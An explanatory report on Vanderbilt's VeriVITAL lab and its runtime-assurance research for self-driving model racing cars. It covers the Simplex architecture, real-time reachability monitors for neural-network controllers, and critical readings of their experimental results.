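# VeriVITAL's research on safe autonomous vehicles and runtime assurance

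## The lab, the racing car and the Simplex architecture

VeriVITAL, the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory, is at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. It works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system cannot do certain things. Some of its research is on vehicles with learned controllers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that learned their behaviour from data rather than following rules an engineer wrote. The lab has verified networks for adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance in advance. For small racing cars, it built a monitor that runs during driving, predicts where each command could take the car, and hands control to a simpler program if a collision is possible.

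Taylor Johnson, who came to Vanderbilt in 2016, directs the lab. Patrick Musau developed the monitor as Johnson's doctoral student, and his dissertation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), collects the work. Nathaniel Hamilton, Diego Manzanas Lopez and Preston Robinette, also graduate students in the group, co-wrote the main papers. Musau credits another member, Hoang-Dung Tran, with early guidance. Tran's dissertation on verifying systems with learned components won an IEEE award in 2021. Stanley Bak, who worked with Johnson at the Air Force Research Laboratory in the summers of 2014 and 2015, sat on Musau's committee. In the dissertation, Musau acknowledges funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department graduate fellowship and the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's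 research agency. Gabor Karsai led Vanderbilt's team in that programme and Johnson was one of the co-investigators, according to the Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*. Johnson's October 2025 curriculum vitae lists about $34.5 million in sponsored research across all subjects.

### The racing car

The F1/10, also written F1TENTH, is an open-source design for turning a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car into a self-driving one. It is now called RoboRacer, the name Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) use for their experiments with it in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*.

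Musau, Hamilton and colleagues first described the monitor in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, presented at a conference in March 2022. Their longer version, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), added moving obstacles and describes the hardware more fully. The car carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and reports them 40 times a second. A stereo camera supplies 20 images a second, and an inertial unit senses the car's motion. An onboard Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer, does all the computing. The software runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is mainly a layer for passing messages between separate programs. For example, the LiDAR driver sends distances to a controller, which then sends out a steering angle.

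Researchers like the car because it is cheap enough to crash. Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024) add in *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* that an accurate simulator makes it easy to develop a program and then move it to the real car. Racing also brings out the conflict that matters here, between driving fast enough to win and driving safely. The car resembles a road vehicle mostly in its sensors and computing. It has to sense, decide and steer with modest hardware, but in the Vanderbilt experiments it shared the track only with cones and other small cars.

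Musau began building and racing an autonomous car in 2019, with Hamilton and Manzanas Lopez as teammates. Musau's *Research Summary* reports a time trial of 21 laps in five minutes without a collision. The program that drove the car, the "disparity extender", uses no machine learning. It detects sudden jumps in the LiDAR distances, which mark the edges of objects, and widens each object by roughly the width of the car so that the car does not clip a corner. Then it steers towards the largest remaining gap. The group later used this program as the fallback for its neural networks.

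### Verification in advance and assurance at run time

One of the networks the group put on the car was DAVE-2, which turns a camera image into a steering angle. Its developers had first used it to drive a full-size Lincoln. The Vanderbilt group trained its copy on recordings from a conventional path-following program that kept a simulated car in the middle of an empty track. The recordings contain no cones, and an engineer cannot tell from the network's parameters how it will steer when one appears.

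It is hard to prove in advance that a neural network will steer safely. Verifying a network means showing that its output has a certain property for every input in a given range. Musau notes that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Methods that always reach a definite answer tend to work only on small networks, while faster ones sometimes return "unknown". Networks in practical use can have millions or billions of parameters.

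Testing does not fill the gap either. Musau and colleagues cite an estimate that matching a model to experimental data by random simulation takes a hundred times as many runs for each additional decimal place of precision. Even with faster computers, a proof or a test campaign covers only the conditions its designers thought to include, and a car on an open road will encounter others.

Verification before deployment and runtime assurance address this in different ways. Verification uses a model of the controller and the vehicle to check whether any permitted starting state can lead to an unsafe one. If the check succeeds, the result holds for every case within the assumptions. If it fails, it often produces a counterexample that engineers can study before anybody is in the car. Runtime assurance monitors the system while it operates and intervenes when it is about to become unsafe. The monitor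 has to check many times a second whether the car could collide with something in the next moments, given its position, the command it has just received and the obstacles around it. Each of these checks is a much smaller problem than verification before deployment.

Musau and colleagues answer that question without analyzing the network's internals. Their monitor examines only what each command would do to the car, so it works equally for a network with a billion parameters or a short hand-written program. However, each check covers only a short period and must finish before the car has moved on. The check is also of little use unless the car has a safer action available.

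### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture provides that alternative with three parts. The complex controller is high-performance but unverified, and in this case is often a neural network. The safety controller is simpler and more cautious, which makes it easier to analyse. The switching logic, or decision module, determines which controller's commands reach the motor and the steering.

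A safety controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft, whose safety controller is a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Musau and colleagues explain the Simplex architecture with an analogy from Bak's earlier work. A driving instructor's car has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and the student may drive, however erratically, as long as the instructor can step in.

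Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s, before the current interest in neural networks, for factories and defence systems whose operators were afraid to update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a manufacturing process and shown it working in a pilot plant. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production.

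The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This fails for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore allowed two programs to give different outputs as long as both met the same requirements, so a trusted program can stay in reserve while a new one runs. They compare this to an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin, either of which will keep an airline passenger alive.

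They demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it was running and put in any bug they liked. According to the report, their changes could make the control better but not worse.

In Simplex, a learned controller can fill the role of the doubtful upgrade, since it may well outperform the old program but nobody can vouch for it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces how Simplex's uses moved from testing new controllers and updating software on live systems to deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the principle more generally, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the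 features of the other.

### Why the switching rule is the hard part

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), which Sha co-wrote, sets two requirements for the switching logic. The logic should guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state, and it should use the complex controller as much as possible. Without the second requirement, the logic could always choose the safety controller. That would be safe if the safety controller were sound, but the complex controller would never drive, and a car whose fallback is to brake would never move.

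The timing of the switch involves a trade-off between speed and safety. Switching too early slows the car unnecessarily, but if the switch comes too late, the safety controller cannot prevent a crash, because a car moving fast and close to a wall may hit it whichever program is steering. The switching rule therefore has to detect danger while there is still room to avoid it.

Siegert and colleagues describe a safety filter from earlier work on the same type of car, which chose between a learned controller and a conventional one by comparing the car's heading with the direction of the intended racing line. The filter missed the danger when a car slid out of a corner at high speed, because the car can stay parallel to the line all the way to the barrier. They dropped the filter and had a person hold down a button while the car was learning to drive.

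In the traditional form of Simplex, engineers must verify both the switching logic and the safety controller. An error in the logic can delay or prevent the handover, and an unverified safety controller may crash the car even after a timely handover. The Vanderbilt car does not meet this standard because Musau and colleagues wanted to study the switching logic and did not try to prove the safety controller safe. They chose the disparity extender as that controller because it was simple and good at avoiding collisions. The proof behind the "provable guarantees of safety" in their abstract covers the monitor's prediction about a command, not what the car does after the safety controller takes over.

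*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a second school, which does not require the safety controller to be proved safe in advance. Instead, the system computes during operation what the backup controller would do next and keeps the latest safe trajectory it found, so that it can return to that trajectory at any time. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), with Bak again a co-author, prove that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though they sometimes issue unsafe commands. Only a system that carries out such checks can do without advance verification, and the racing-car monitor projects forward the complex controller's command but not the safety controller's response.

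### Reachable sets and false alarms

The monitor checks a command using the reachable set, which is all the states the car could enter within a given time, from the given starting states, inputs and disturbances. If the car doesn't touch a wall, a cone or another car in any of those states, the command is safe for that time. A single simulated run isn't enough for this check because it gives only one path from one exact starting point. The real car's position and speed are known only approximately, and friction or drag may push it off the simulated path.

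For most vehicles, nobody can compute this set exactly. Even linear equations of motion have an exact answer only if they have a special structure, and the equations of a steering car are nonlinear. Researchers instead compute an over-approximation, which contains every state the system can reach and usually some it cannot. The Vanderbilt algorithm builds its over-approximation from boxes.

Such a set can cause false alarms, but it cannot cause the monitor to miss a possible collision. Suppose that in the next second the car could reach any point in a strip of floor 30 centimetres wide, and that the computed strip is 40 centimetres wide, with 5 extra on each side. If a cone is 3 centimetres outside the true strip, the monitor raises a false alarm because the cone is inside the computed strip, although the car could not hit it. Any cone inside the true strip is also inside the computed one,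 so the monitor reports a possible collision.

This holds only for collisions that are possible under the model's assumptions. If the tyres slip more than the assumed disturbances permit, or an obstacle is missing from the monitor's map, the real car can leave the computed set or hit something that the monitor never checked. Engineers can allow for more slip and sensor error by enlarging the assumed ranges, but this also enlarges the computed set and causes more false alarms. Each false alarm takes control away from the faster controller. If the set is so large that it always touches a wall, the safety controller drives all the time.

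## How the monitor predicts whether a command is safe

The racing-car monitor developed from a method for an inverted pendulum. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes the best possible switching rule, which is to predict the next state under the complex controller's command and check whether the safety controller could recover from there. Engineers could simulate the recovery in advance from a grid of starting states, but the grid soon becomes too large. With 11 variables and 100 values of each, there are 10²² starting states, and at a microsecond per simulation, simulating them all would take 317 million years.

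Designers can calculate an ellipsoid, a rounded region of states in which the safety controller provably keeps the system within its limits. But the ellipsoid leaves out many states from which the safety controller could recover, so the system switches away from the complex controller more often than necessary. Bak and colleagues therefore let the pendulum leave the ellipsoid, as long as a reachable set computed in real time shows that the safety controller will bring it back without breaking any limit. The computation only has to cover the return to the ellipsoid, so a short time horizon is enough. This more than doubled the region in which the complex controller could operate. Their slides report an improvement of 227%, and simulations suggested that no method could achieve more than 247%.

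Existing reachability tools were not built to run inside a control loop, so the group wrote a small C program that avoids recursion and dynamic data structures. Bak and colleagues later ran it on ARM processors and on small, cheap Atmel AVR microcontrollers. In their 2016 journal article, they describe this as the first real-time computation of its kind on embedded hardware.

Musau and colleagues kept the algorithm but changed what it checks. On the car, it projects the complex controller's command forward in time to check for a collision. It does not use an ellipsoid or check whether the safety controller can recover.

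### Moving the faces of a box

The algorithm is a form of face-lifting, a method Thao Dang and Oded Maler published in 1998. It starts with a box containing every state the system might be in now and calculates how fast each face of the box could move. It then moves the faces and repeats the process with the new box.

Suppose a car is somewhere in the first 2 centimetres of a straight track, moving at between 0.95 and 1.05 metres per second. In a tenth of a second, the front face of the box moves 10.5 centimetres, the farthest the car could travel, and the rear face moves 9.5 centimetres, the least it could travel. The new box runs from 9.5 to 12.5 centimetres. It has grown from 2 centimetres to 3 and contains every position the car could have reached.

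Usually the speed of a face depends on where the system is, and the system moves during the step. The slides by Bak and colleagues show how the algorithm handles this:

1. The user supplies a function that gives the highest and lowest rate of change of each variable anywhere in a given box.
2. From these rates, the algorithm estimates how far each face could move in the desired time step. It attaches a thin box of that width to the face, called a neighbourhood.
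3. It recalculates the rates inside each neighbourhood, because the system may enter it during the step. If a width doubles, or a face that was moving inwards turns out to move outwards, it rebuilds the neighbourhoods.
4. It finds the earliest time at which any face could leave its neighbourhood, advances all the faces by that time, and starts again.

The box contains every reachable state because the rates hold throughout each neighbourhood and no face leaves its neighbourhood during the step. The amount of computation is also limited, because a width can double only a finite number of times and each advance covers at least half the desired step.

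The boxes grow too large over time. If the true set of states is a thin diagonal strip, a box with upright sides must include two large empty corners. The next step starts from the whole box, so its result must also enclose everything reachable from those corners. This "wrapping effect" makes the method poor over long periods, but the method is simple and fast over a second or so.

### The model of the car

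To bound the rates, the monitor needs equations of motion. Musau and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. It has four variables: the position coordinates x and y, the heading θ and the speed v. A dot means rate of change:

- ẋ = v cos θ
- ẏ = v sin θ
- θ̇ = v tan(δ) / (l_f + l_r)
- v̇ = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h)

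The commands are the steering angle δ and the throttle u. The lengths l_f and l_r are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear, each 0.225 metres, so the wheelbase is 0.45 metres. In the last equation, the speed approaches c_m(u − c_h) at a rate set by c_a. Musau and colleagues recorded the car driving and used MATLAB to find the constants that fitted best. For the physical car, c_a is 2.98, so the speed closes about 63% of the gap to its final value every third of a second. The simulated car responds more slowly and has its own constants.

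The model assumes that the tyres do not slip sideways. It is normally accurate for speeds below 5 metres per second, and the group drove at 1.5 or less because a lap of its laboratory track was only about 13 metres. In the longer paper, Musau and colleagues also replaced the model's fixed constants with ranges and added bounded disturbances to the speed and heading, to account for friction and drag. Face-lifting can use these ranges directly because it needs only the highest and lowest rates of change.

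### One control period

The controller issues a command every 50 milliseconds, which is the control period. The complex controller chooses the steering angle, while a separate program holds the throttle at a constant speed. The monitor starts from the latest estimate of the car's state and projects it forward over a horizon, T_reach, of 1.0 second, assuming the command stays the same. Musau and colleagues chose this horizon by measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second. They limited the monitor's computation time, T_runtime, to 25 milliseconds so that the check would finish within the control period.

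The first pass uses 0.1-second steps, which gives 10 boxes. The monitor enlarges each box to allow for the car's size and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set. This set contains a rectangle around each cone, a line of closely spaced points along each wall and, in the longer paper, the predicted positions of other cars. If no box overlaps the unsafe set, the command is safe for one second under the model's assumptions.

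If a box does overlap, the danger may be real or an artifact of the over-approximation. The monitor abandons the pass, halves the step and tries again with smaller, more accurate boxes. It also uses spare time to refine a prediction that already shows no collision. An unfinished pass cannot rule out a collision later in the second, so before starting another, the monitor estimates whether it has time to finish. It assumes the next pass will take twice as long as the last, adds a margin, and stops if the total exceeds the time budget.

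If the final result is unsafe, the safety controller takes over. The monitor keeps checking what the complex controller would have done, and returns control to that controller only after its commands have stayed safe for 25 periods, or 1.25 seconds. The longer paper uses 30 periods, or 1.5 seconds. Without this delay, control could switch between the two many times a second, which can itself make the car unstable.

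Predicting other cars is harder, because nobody knows what their controllers will do. Musau and colleagues assume that each opponent keeps its current speed and direction for the next second. The monitor can allow for errors in measuring these, but a car that swerves may leave its predicted set. The test can also classify a safe command as unsafe. As the paper defines it, the unsafe set contains everywhere an opponent could be at any time during that second, and the monitor does not check whether both cars would be in the same place at the same time. Suppose one car follows another with a gap of 70 centimetres, both travelling at 1 metre per second. They never touch, but the rear car's predicted path includes the front car's current position, so the command is unsafe by this definition.

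### A turn beside a wall

Suppose the car travels at 1.0 metre per second and the controller commands a steering angle of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The heading changes by tan(0.2)/0.45, or 0.45 radians per second. After one second the car has turned about 26 degrees, and its centre is 0.97 metres ahead and 0.22 metres to the side of where it started.

In this example, a wall on that side runs parallel to the car's original direction, 53 centimetres from the car's centre. The calculation allows 30 centimetres around the centre for the car's body, enough to cover a car about 30 centimetres wide and 50 long at any angle. The body reaches at most 52.1 centimetres to the side, so the car just misses the wall. The table applies the face-lifting rule to this turn, assuming that the starting state is known exactly and the speed is constant.

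| Pass | Step (seconds) | Boxes | Farthest predicted reach to the side (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 54.3 | unsafe |
| 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 53.2 | unsafe |
| 3 | 0.025 | 40 | 52.7 | safe |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 80 | 52.4 | safe |
| 5 | 0.00625 | 160 | 52.3 | safe |

The early passes overestimate the car's reach because the algorithm uses the fastest sideways speed in each step, which occurs at the end, when the car has turned furthest. Shorter steps reduce this error, enough for the third pass to remove the false alarm, but they cannot remove uncertainty about where the car started. If the car's sideways position is known only to within 2 centimetres either way, the predicted reach stays above 54 centimetres in every pass and the monitor always reports danger.

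Each pass has twice as many boxes as the one before, so computation time grows exponentially with the number of passes but linearly with the number of boxes. Musau and colleagues give the time as O(2^k) and define k as the number of boxes, which would make 160 boxes infeasible to compute. Their rule that the next pass takes twice as long fits O(2^k) only if k is the number of passes.

### Execution times

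Musau and colleagues timed the monitor on a Dell XPS 15 laptop, which ran the simulator, and on the car's Jetson TX2. The table gives their results at 1.0 metre per second. A missed deadline is a check that took longer than the time allowed.

| Computer | Budget (ms) | Mean time (ms) | Slowest check, averaged over runs (ms) | Mean passes | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 | 6.85 | 11.10 | 4.08 | 0.27% |
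| Laptop | 25 | 14.86 | 28.36 | 5.06 | 2.83% |
| Jetson TX2 | 10 | 5.56 | 14.36 | 5.12 | 1.61% |
| Jetson TX2 | 25 | 9.36 | 31.60 | 8.69 | 0.03% |

On the laptop, allowing two and a half times as long added only one more pass, as expected when each pass takes twice as long as the one before. The small Jetson made more passes in less time than the laptop because it finished fewer of them, so the counts don't show which computer is faster. The Jetson's physical track was mostly less than a metre wide, while the laptop's simulated track was at least two metres wide, so the Jetson's passes often ended early at a predicted collision with a wall. The monitor then restarted with a smaller step until it reached a minimum set for numerical accuracy.

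In the hardware experiments, the Jetson also did less computing than it would in a self-contained car. Musau and colleagues ran the learned controllers on a separate computer because the camera network used too much of the Jetson's capacity. The results show that the monitor can run on the Jetson, but not that it can run there alongside a large network.

A check that runs slightly over 25 milliseconds still finishes before the next command. But the software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will run. A real-time operating system would give the monitor priority and make its timing more predictable. The group's worst-case times are only the slowest checks it observed. On the Jetson, these varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 milliseconds around the 31.6 milliseconds in the table.

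*WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) addresses this problem using a version of the algorithm with a proven limit on its running time. A single factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of steps, so the program can choose a precision that fits the time left. The smallest limit Lübke and Schupp report is 32.9 milliseconds, on an Infineon microprocessor. That would exceed the car's 25-millisecond budget but fit within its control period, although they did not test this version on the car.

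### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only the monitor's prediction about a command, and only while the model's assumptions hold. The monitor also assumes that the command stays the same for the full second it predicts, although the car will receive about 20 commands in that time. This mainly causes false alarms. A controller that is steering correctly through a bend would often hit the wall if it held the wheel still for a full second, so the monitor may take control away from it unnecessarily. Avoiding this would require predicting how the controller will respond as the car moves. For a network that steers by camera, the monitor would have to generate the camera's view from every possible future position, and Musau and colleagues do not know how to do that in a useful way.

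The more serious gap is that the monitor does not check the path the car will take after a switch. When it approves a command, it has predicted that holding that command will keep the car clear of the walls and cones for the next second. If the following command fails the check, the car could in principle keep using the old one for the remaining 0.95 seconds while it looked for a better one. Instead, it switches to the disparity extender. In the longer paper, the group limits this controller to 0.3 metres per second and makes it stop if an obstacle comes within half a metre, which makes a crash less likely but not impossible. The pendulum design closed this gap by computing the safety controller's return to the ellipsoid.

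Even a verified safety controller cannot prevent a collision from an inevitable collision state, where every possible action ends in one. For example, another car may swerve in front and leave no room to brake or turn. Musau and colleagues list three requirements for avoiding such states: accounting for the car's own dynamics, accounting for how the surroundings will change, and doing both over an infinite horizon. Reachable sets can meet the first two if the predictions of other cars are right. The third is impossible in practice, and a longer horizon only makes such states less likely.

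### Groups of vehicles and backward reachability

The pendulum method covered only one system at a time. In *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), the final report on a two-year Air Force Research Laboratory project, Johnson sets out to extend it to groups such as drone swarms. Each drone could carry its own Simplex architecture, but Johnson asks what would happen if they all switched to their safety controllers at once, and what a safety controller for the whole group would be.

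In 2019 Tran, Musau, Johnson and two colleagues used real-time reachability to check that quadcopters on a shared search mission would not collide. Musau and colleagues report that the method ran only in simulation and could in theory handle more than 64 aircraft. The method is no longer limited to a single vehicle, but it is mainly a way to plan provably safe routes, whereas the racing-car monitor has to deal with a controller whose plans are unknown.

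Hamilton-Jacobi reachability comes closer to solving the problem of inevitable collisions. It works backwards from a collision to find the states from which no steering or braking can prevent it if disturbances push the car in the worst possible direction. A monitor with this set could switch just before the car entered it. The usual method calculates a value at every point of a grid over all the variables, so each added variable multiplies the computation. With 100 values for each of the car's four variables, the grid has 100 million points. The time face-lifting takes per step typically grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

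Custom chips can speed up the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation enough for it to run in real time for some systems. In 2022, Musau and colleagues knew of no version with strong real-time guarantees, but they considered the approach attractive for systems with few variables.

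## What the experiments with F1/10 cars found

A learned controller that drives well on its training track may crash when something changes. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing* (Hamilton et al., 2022), also a chapter of Musau's dissertation, measured how often this happened. "Zero-shot" means that the controllers were tested in new conditions without further training. They also had no monitor.

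The study compared two ways of training a network. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The expert was pure pursuit, a conventional program that steers towards a point ahead on a planned path, which here ran along the middle of the track. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions and receives a reward, here for progress around the track. This reward encourages the car to cut corners and pass close to walls.

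All the networks had the same small design, which turns nine LiDAR distances into one steering angle, and all trained at a constant speed of 1.0 metre per second. One imitation-learning network trained on a single simulated track, Porto, and another on Porto and two more tracks, Walker and Barca. Two reinforcement-learning networks, one using the DDPG algorithm and the other SAC, trained only on Porto. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its steering, while SAC is designed to gather varied experience throughout training. The group tested the best of at least three networks of each kind.

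The table shows the share of runs without a collision, from 30 simulated runs per setting and 10 on the real car. The speed is 1.0 metre per second unless stated otherwise.

| Controller | Porto | Porto, 1.5 m/s | Porto with cones | Walker | Barca | Real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one track | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Imitation, three tracks | 100% | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
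| DDPG | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 100% | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No controller passed every test, and success in one setting did not predict success in another. The imitation network trained on three tracks was the most reliable on the simulated tracks, two of which the other networks had never seen. But on the real track, it crashed before the end of the first turn in all ten runs. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that it was fitted too closely to the simulator, where the car could always keep a metre away from the left wall.

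SAC was the only controller that could steer around cones, although none of the four had encountered any in training. It failed at a junction on Walker and a sharp bend on Barca. On the real track, it bumped the wall nearly five times per run, which would have counted as collisions in the simulated tests. Some imitation networks could not complete a lap despite very low error in training.

Cars controlled by the reinforcement-learning networks travelled farther, about 143 metres in a minute on the Porto track, compared with 121 to 125 metres for the imitation networks. These distances are useful only for comparing the controllers, because a car travelling at the stated speed would cover about 60 metres in a minute.

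### The monitor with walls and cones

In their conference study, Musau and colleagues used the monitor to supervise four learned controllers. One was the camera network DAVE-2, which has about 1.6 million parameters. Two were small LiDAR networks with the design described above, one trained by imitation and the other with SAC. The fourth multiplied 271 LiDAR distances by a table of weights found by a method called augmented random search (ARS).

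The group ran 1,440 one-minute simulations covering every combination of the four controllers, three speeds and two computation budgets, with and without six randomly placed cones. The monitor had the cones' positions in advance, so these runs did not test whether the car could detect obstacles.

The car collided in 93 runs, or 6.5%. Of these collisions, 53 happened in the 240 runs that used the two imitation networks at 1.5 metres per second. The car crashed in 22% of those runs, compared with about 3% of the others. A longer horizon eliminated the 53 collisions in later runs. Musau and colleagues say the simulated car needed the longer horizon because the simulator's friction differs from the real car's.

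The researchers describe the overall result as a 93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour. This figure is how often the whole system avoided a collision, and it includes runs in which the car would not have crashed even without the monitor. They did not repeat the runs with the monitor switched off, so the figure can't be used to tell how many collisions the monitor prevented.

The monitor also let the learned controllers drive much less of the time as speed increased. The table gives the share of time each one was in control in runs without cones. The last column is for the 25-millisecond budget.

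| Controller | Simulated, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, 1.0 m/s | Simulated, 1.5 m/s | Real track, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 (camera) | 94% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| LiDAR imitation | 99% | 95% | 44% | 14% |
| SAC | 50% | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| ARS | 69% | 50% | 31% | 24% |

Cones reduced these shares further for most controllers. At 1.0 metre per second, for example, DAVE-2's fell from 79% to 54%.

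In the transfer study, a SAC network of the same design completed all 30 runs on its training track at 1.0 metre per second without colliding, and with no monitor. With the monitor, SAC controlled the car only 11% of the time at that speed on an empty training track. The comparison is rough, but if the two networks drove alike, most of the interventions were unnecessary. SAC tends to turn close to walls, which would explain the interventions, because the monitor assumes that the car will hold its current steering angle for a full second.

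On the real car, the group made 80 runs at 0.5 and 1.0 metre per second, five for each combination of controller, speed and budget. The car never collided, but the learned controllers drove only about 9 to 26% of the time. Musau and colleagues mainly blame the narrow track, where the predicted path often reached a wall. The walls were also made of flexible hose with ridges and occasional gaps, while the simulator's walls were smooth.

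The car had no collisions on the real track, but the track had no room for cones and the safety controller drove most of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that the safety controller can drive an empty track than that a learned controller can be made safe. In the transfer study, the imitation network trained on one track had driven the same circuit ten times without a monitor and never touched a wall. A LiDAR network of the same design controlled the monitored car for at most a quarter of the time.

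### Racing against other cars

The longer study by Musau and colleagues did compare runs with and without Simplex. It used simulated races between two or three cars, and the controllers were pure pursuit, DAVE-2 and the disparity extender. The opponents also used the disparity extender, at 0.5 metres per second, so that a faster car would have to overtake. Each controller raced at three speeds, with and without cones, for five one-minute runs per setting. Adding up the results gives these totals:

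| Controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| DAVE-2 (camera) | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The results with pure pursuit are the clearest evidence that the monitor can work as intended. This controller follows its path regardless of obstacles, and it crashed in every run of a two-car race at 0.5 metres per second with cones on the track. The monitor did not intervene in those runs, but it classified 97% of the controller's commands as safe. With Simplex switched on, 94% were classified as safe and the crashes stopped. The monitor therefore left most of the driving to the controller and intervened in the few moments when it was needed.

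The share of commands classified as safe is a poor measure of crash risk by itself. In a three-car race with cones at 1.0 metre per second, the monitor classified only 64% of the disparity extender's commands as safe, but the car never crashed, even without Simplex. Musau and colleagues explain that the disparity extender steers for the largest gap, which often takes the car close to walls and other cars.

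DAVE-2 benefited less from Simplex. All 12 of its remaining collisions were in two-car races, and in one setting, with cones and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, it crashed in four of five runs. In three-car races, it crashed in 19 of 30 runs without Simplex and in none with it. These differences may be partly due to chance, because each setting had only five runs. A car that crashes in 45% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing five without a crash.

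Simplex made the disparity extender perform much worse in two-car races at 0.5 metres per second, where the car had no collisions without Simplex and crashed in all ten runs with it. In every other setting, Simplex brought the car's collisions to zero. Musau and colleagues say that collisions with this controller decreased, which is true of the faster races but not of the total.

They do not explain the reversal. Judging from the design, the opponent may have run into the car from behind. The safety controller drives at 0.3 metres per second, slower than the opponent's 0.5, and stops near obstacles. The monitor approved only about 17% of commands in these races, so the car would have been slow or stationary much of the time. However, this does not explain why three-car races at the same speed had no collisions.

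A much longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions in later runs but also greatly increased the use of the safety controller. Musau and colleagues note that this may be acceptable for some purposes and not for others. All the collision figures come from simulation. The group also raced two physical cars and reported their computing times.

### The price of uncertainty

Musau and colleagues used more than 6,000 one-minute runs to measure the drawbacks of allowing for errors in the model and in the car's estimated position. With DAVE-2 as the complex controller, they gradually widened the ranges for the constants in the car's speed equation.

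They did this first with the exact position from the simulator and then with an estimate from a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the car's position and direction and refines them with sensor data. The monitor used all of these guesses instead of their average. The area in the table is the total for all the predicted boxes. It includes overlaps more than once, so only its growth is meaningful.

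| Uncertainty in the constants | DAVE-2 in control, exact position | DAVE-2 in control, estimated position | Area, exact position | Area, estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% | 2.9 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 80% | 73% | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| 20% | 63% | 58% | 14.6 | 23.5 |
| 30% | 45% | 42% | 24.1 | 34.4 |
| 40% | 37% | 18% | 39.4 | 591.9 |
| 45% | 38% | 1.6% | 47.7 | 2,443.2 |

Uncertainty of up to 10% had little effect. At 45%, DAVE-2 drove less than half as much as before when the position was exact, and hardly at all when it was estimated. The area grew about 16-fold with an exact position and 240-fold with an estimated one. A longer horizon increases this growth.

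The fitted model closely matched recordings of the real car, so the lower levels are probably closer to laboratory conditions. A different floor or worn tyres could change the constants. Uncertainty about other cars' positions and speeds had less effect, because it matters only when the cars are close together.

### Using predictions to plan a route

The monitor can reject a command only after a controller has chosen it. In the dissertation, Musau also tries using predictions of other cars' movements at an earlier stage, when choosing where to drive. The method, model-predictive control, uses a model of the car to find the best series of commands for a short period ahead. The car carries out the first part of the series, and the program then recalculates from the new position.

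The planner works in four steps:

1. It marks nearby obstacles from the LiDAR data and uses real-time reachability to predict where each opponent could go.
2. Pure pursuit or the disparity extender suggests a target point.
3. An optimisation program looks for a set of straight lines that separates the car and its target from everything it must avoid. The lines enclose a convex region, meaning one with no dents, because such regions make the next calculation easier.
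4. The controller looks for commands that take the car quickly towards the target without leaving the region.

Musau tested the planner only in simulation, with exact positions for all the cars. In races without obstacles, it avoided collisions in 0 to 30% of runs, depending on the track, the number of cars and the source of the target point. Pure pursuit alone avoided collisions in every two-car run on Porto and Walker, and in 70% and 88% of three-car runs there. Both pure pursuit and the new planner crashed in every run on Barca. An established form of model-predictive control, which confines the car to a corridor between two parallel lines, avoided collisions in 50% of runs at best.

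With fixed or moving obstacles on the track, the new planner crashed in every run, and no other method avoided collisions in more than 13% of runs. The planner also had trouble in simpler two-car races on Barca, where it averaged no more than 0.06 metres per second and the runs ended in a collision after about five and a half seconds.

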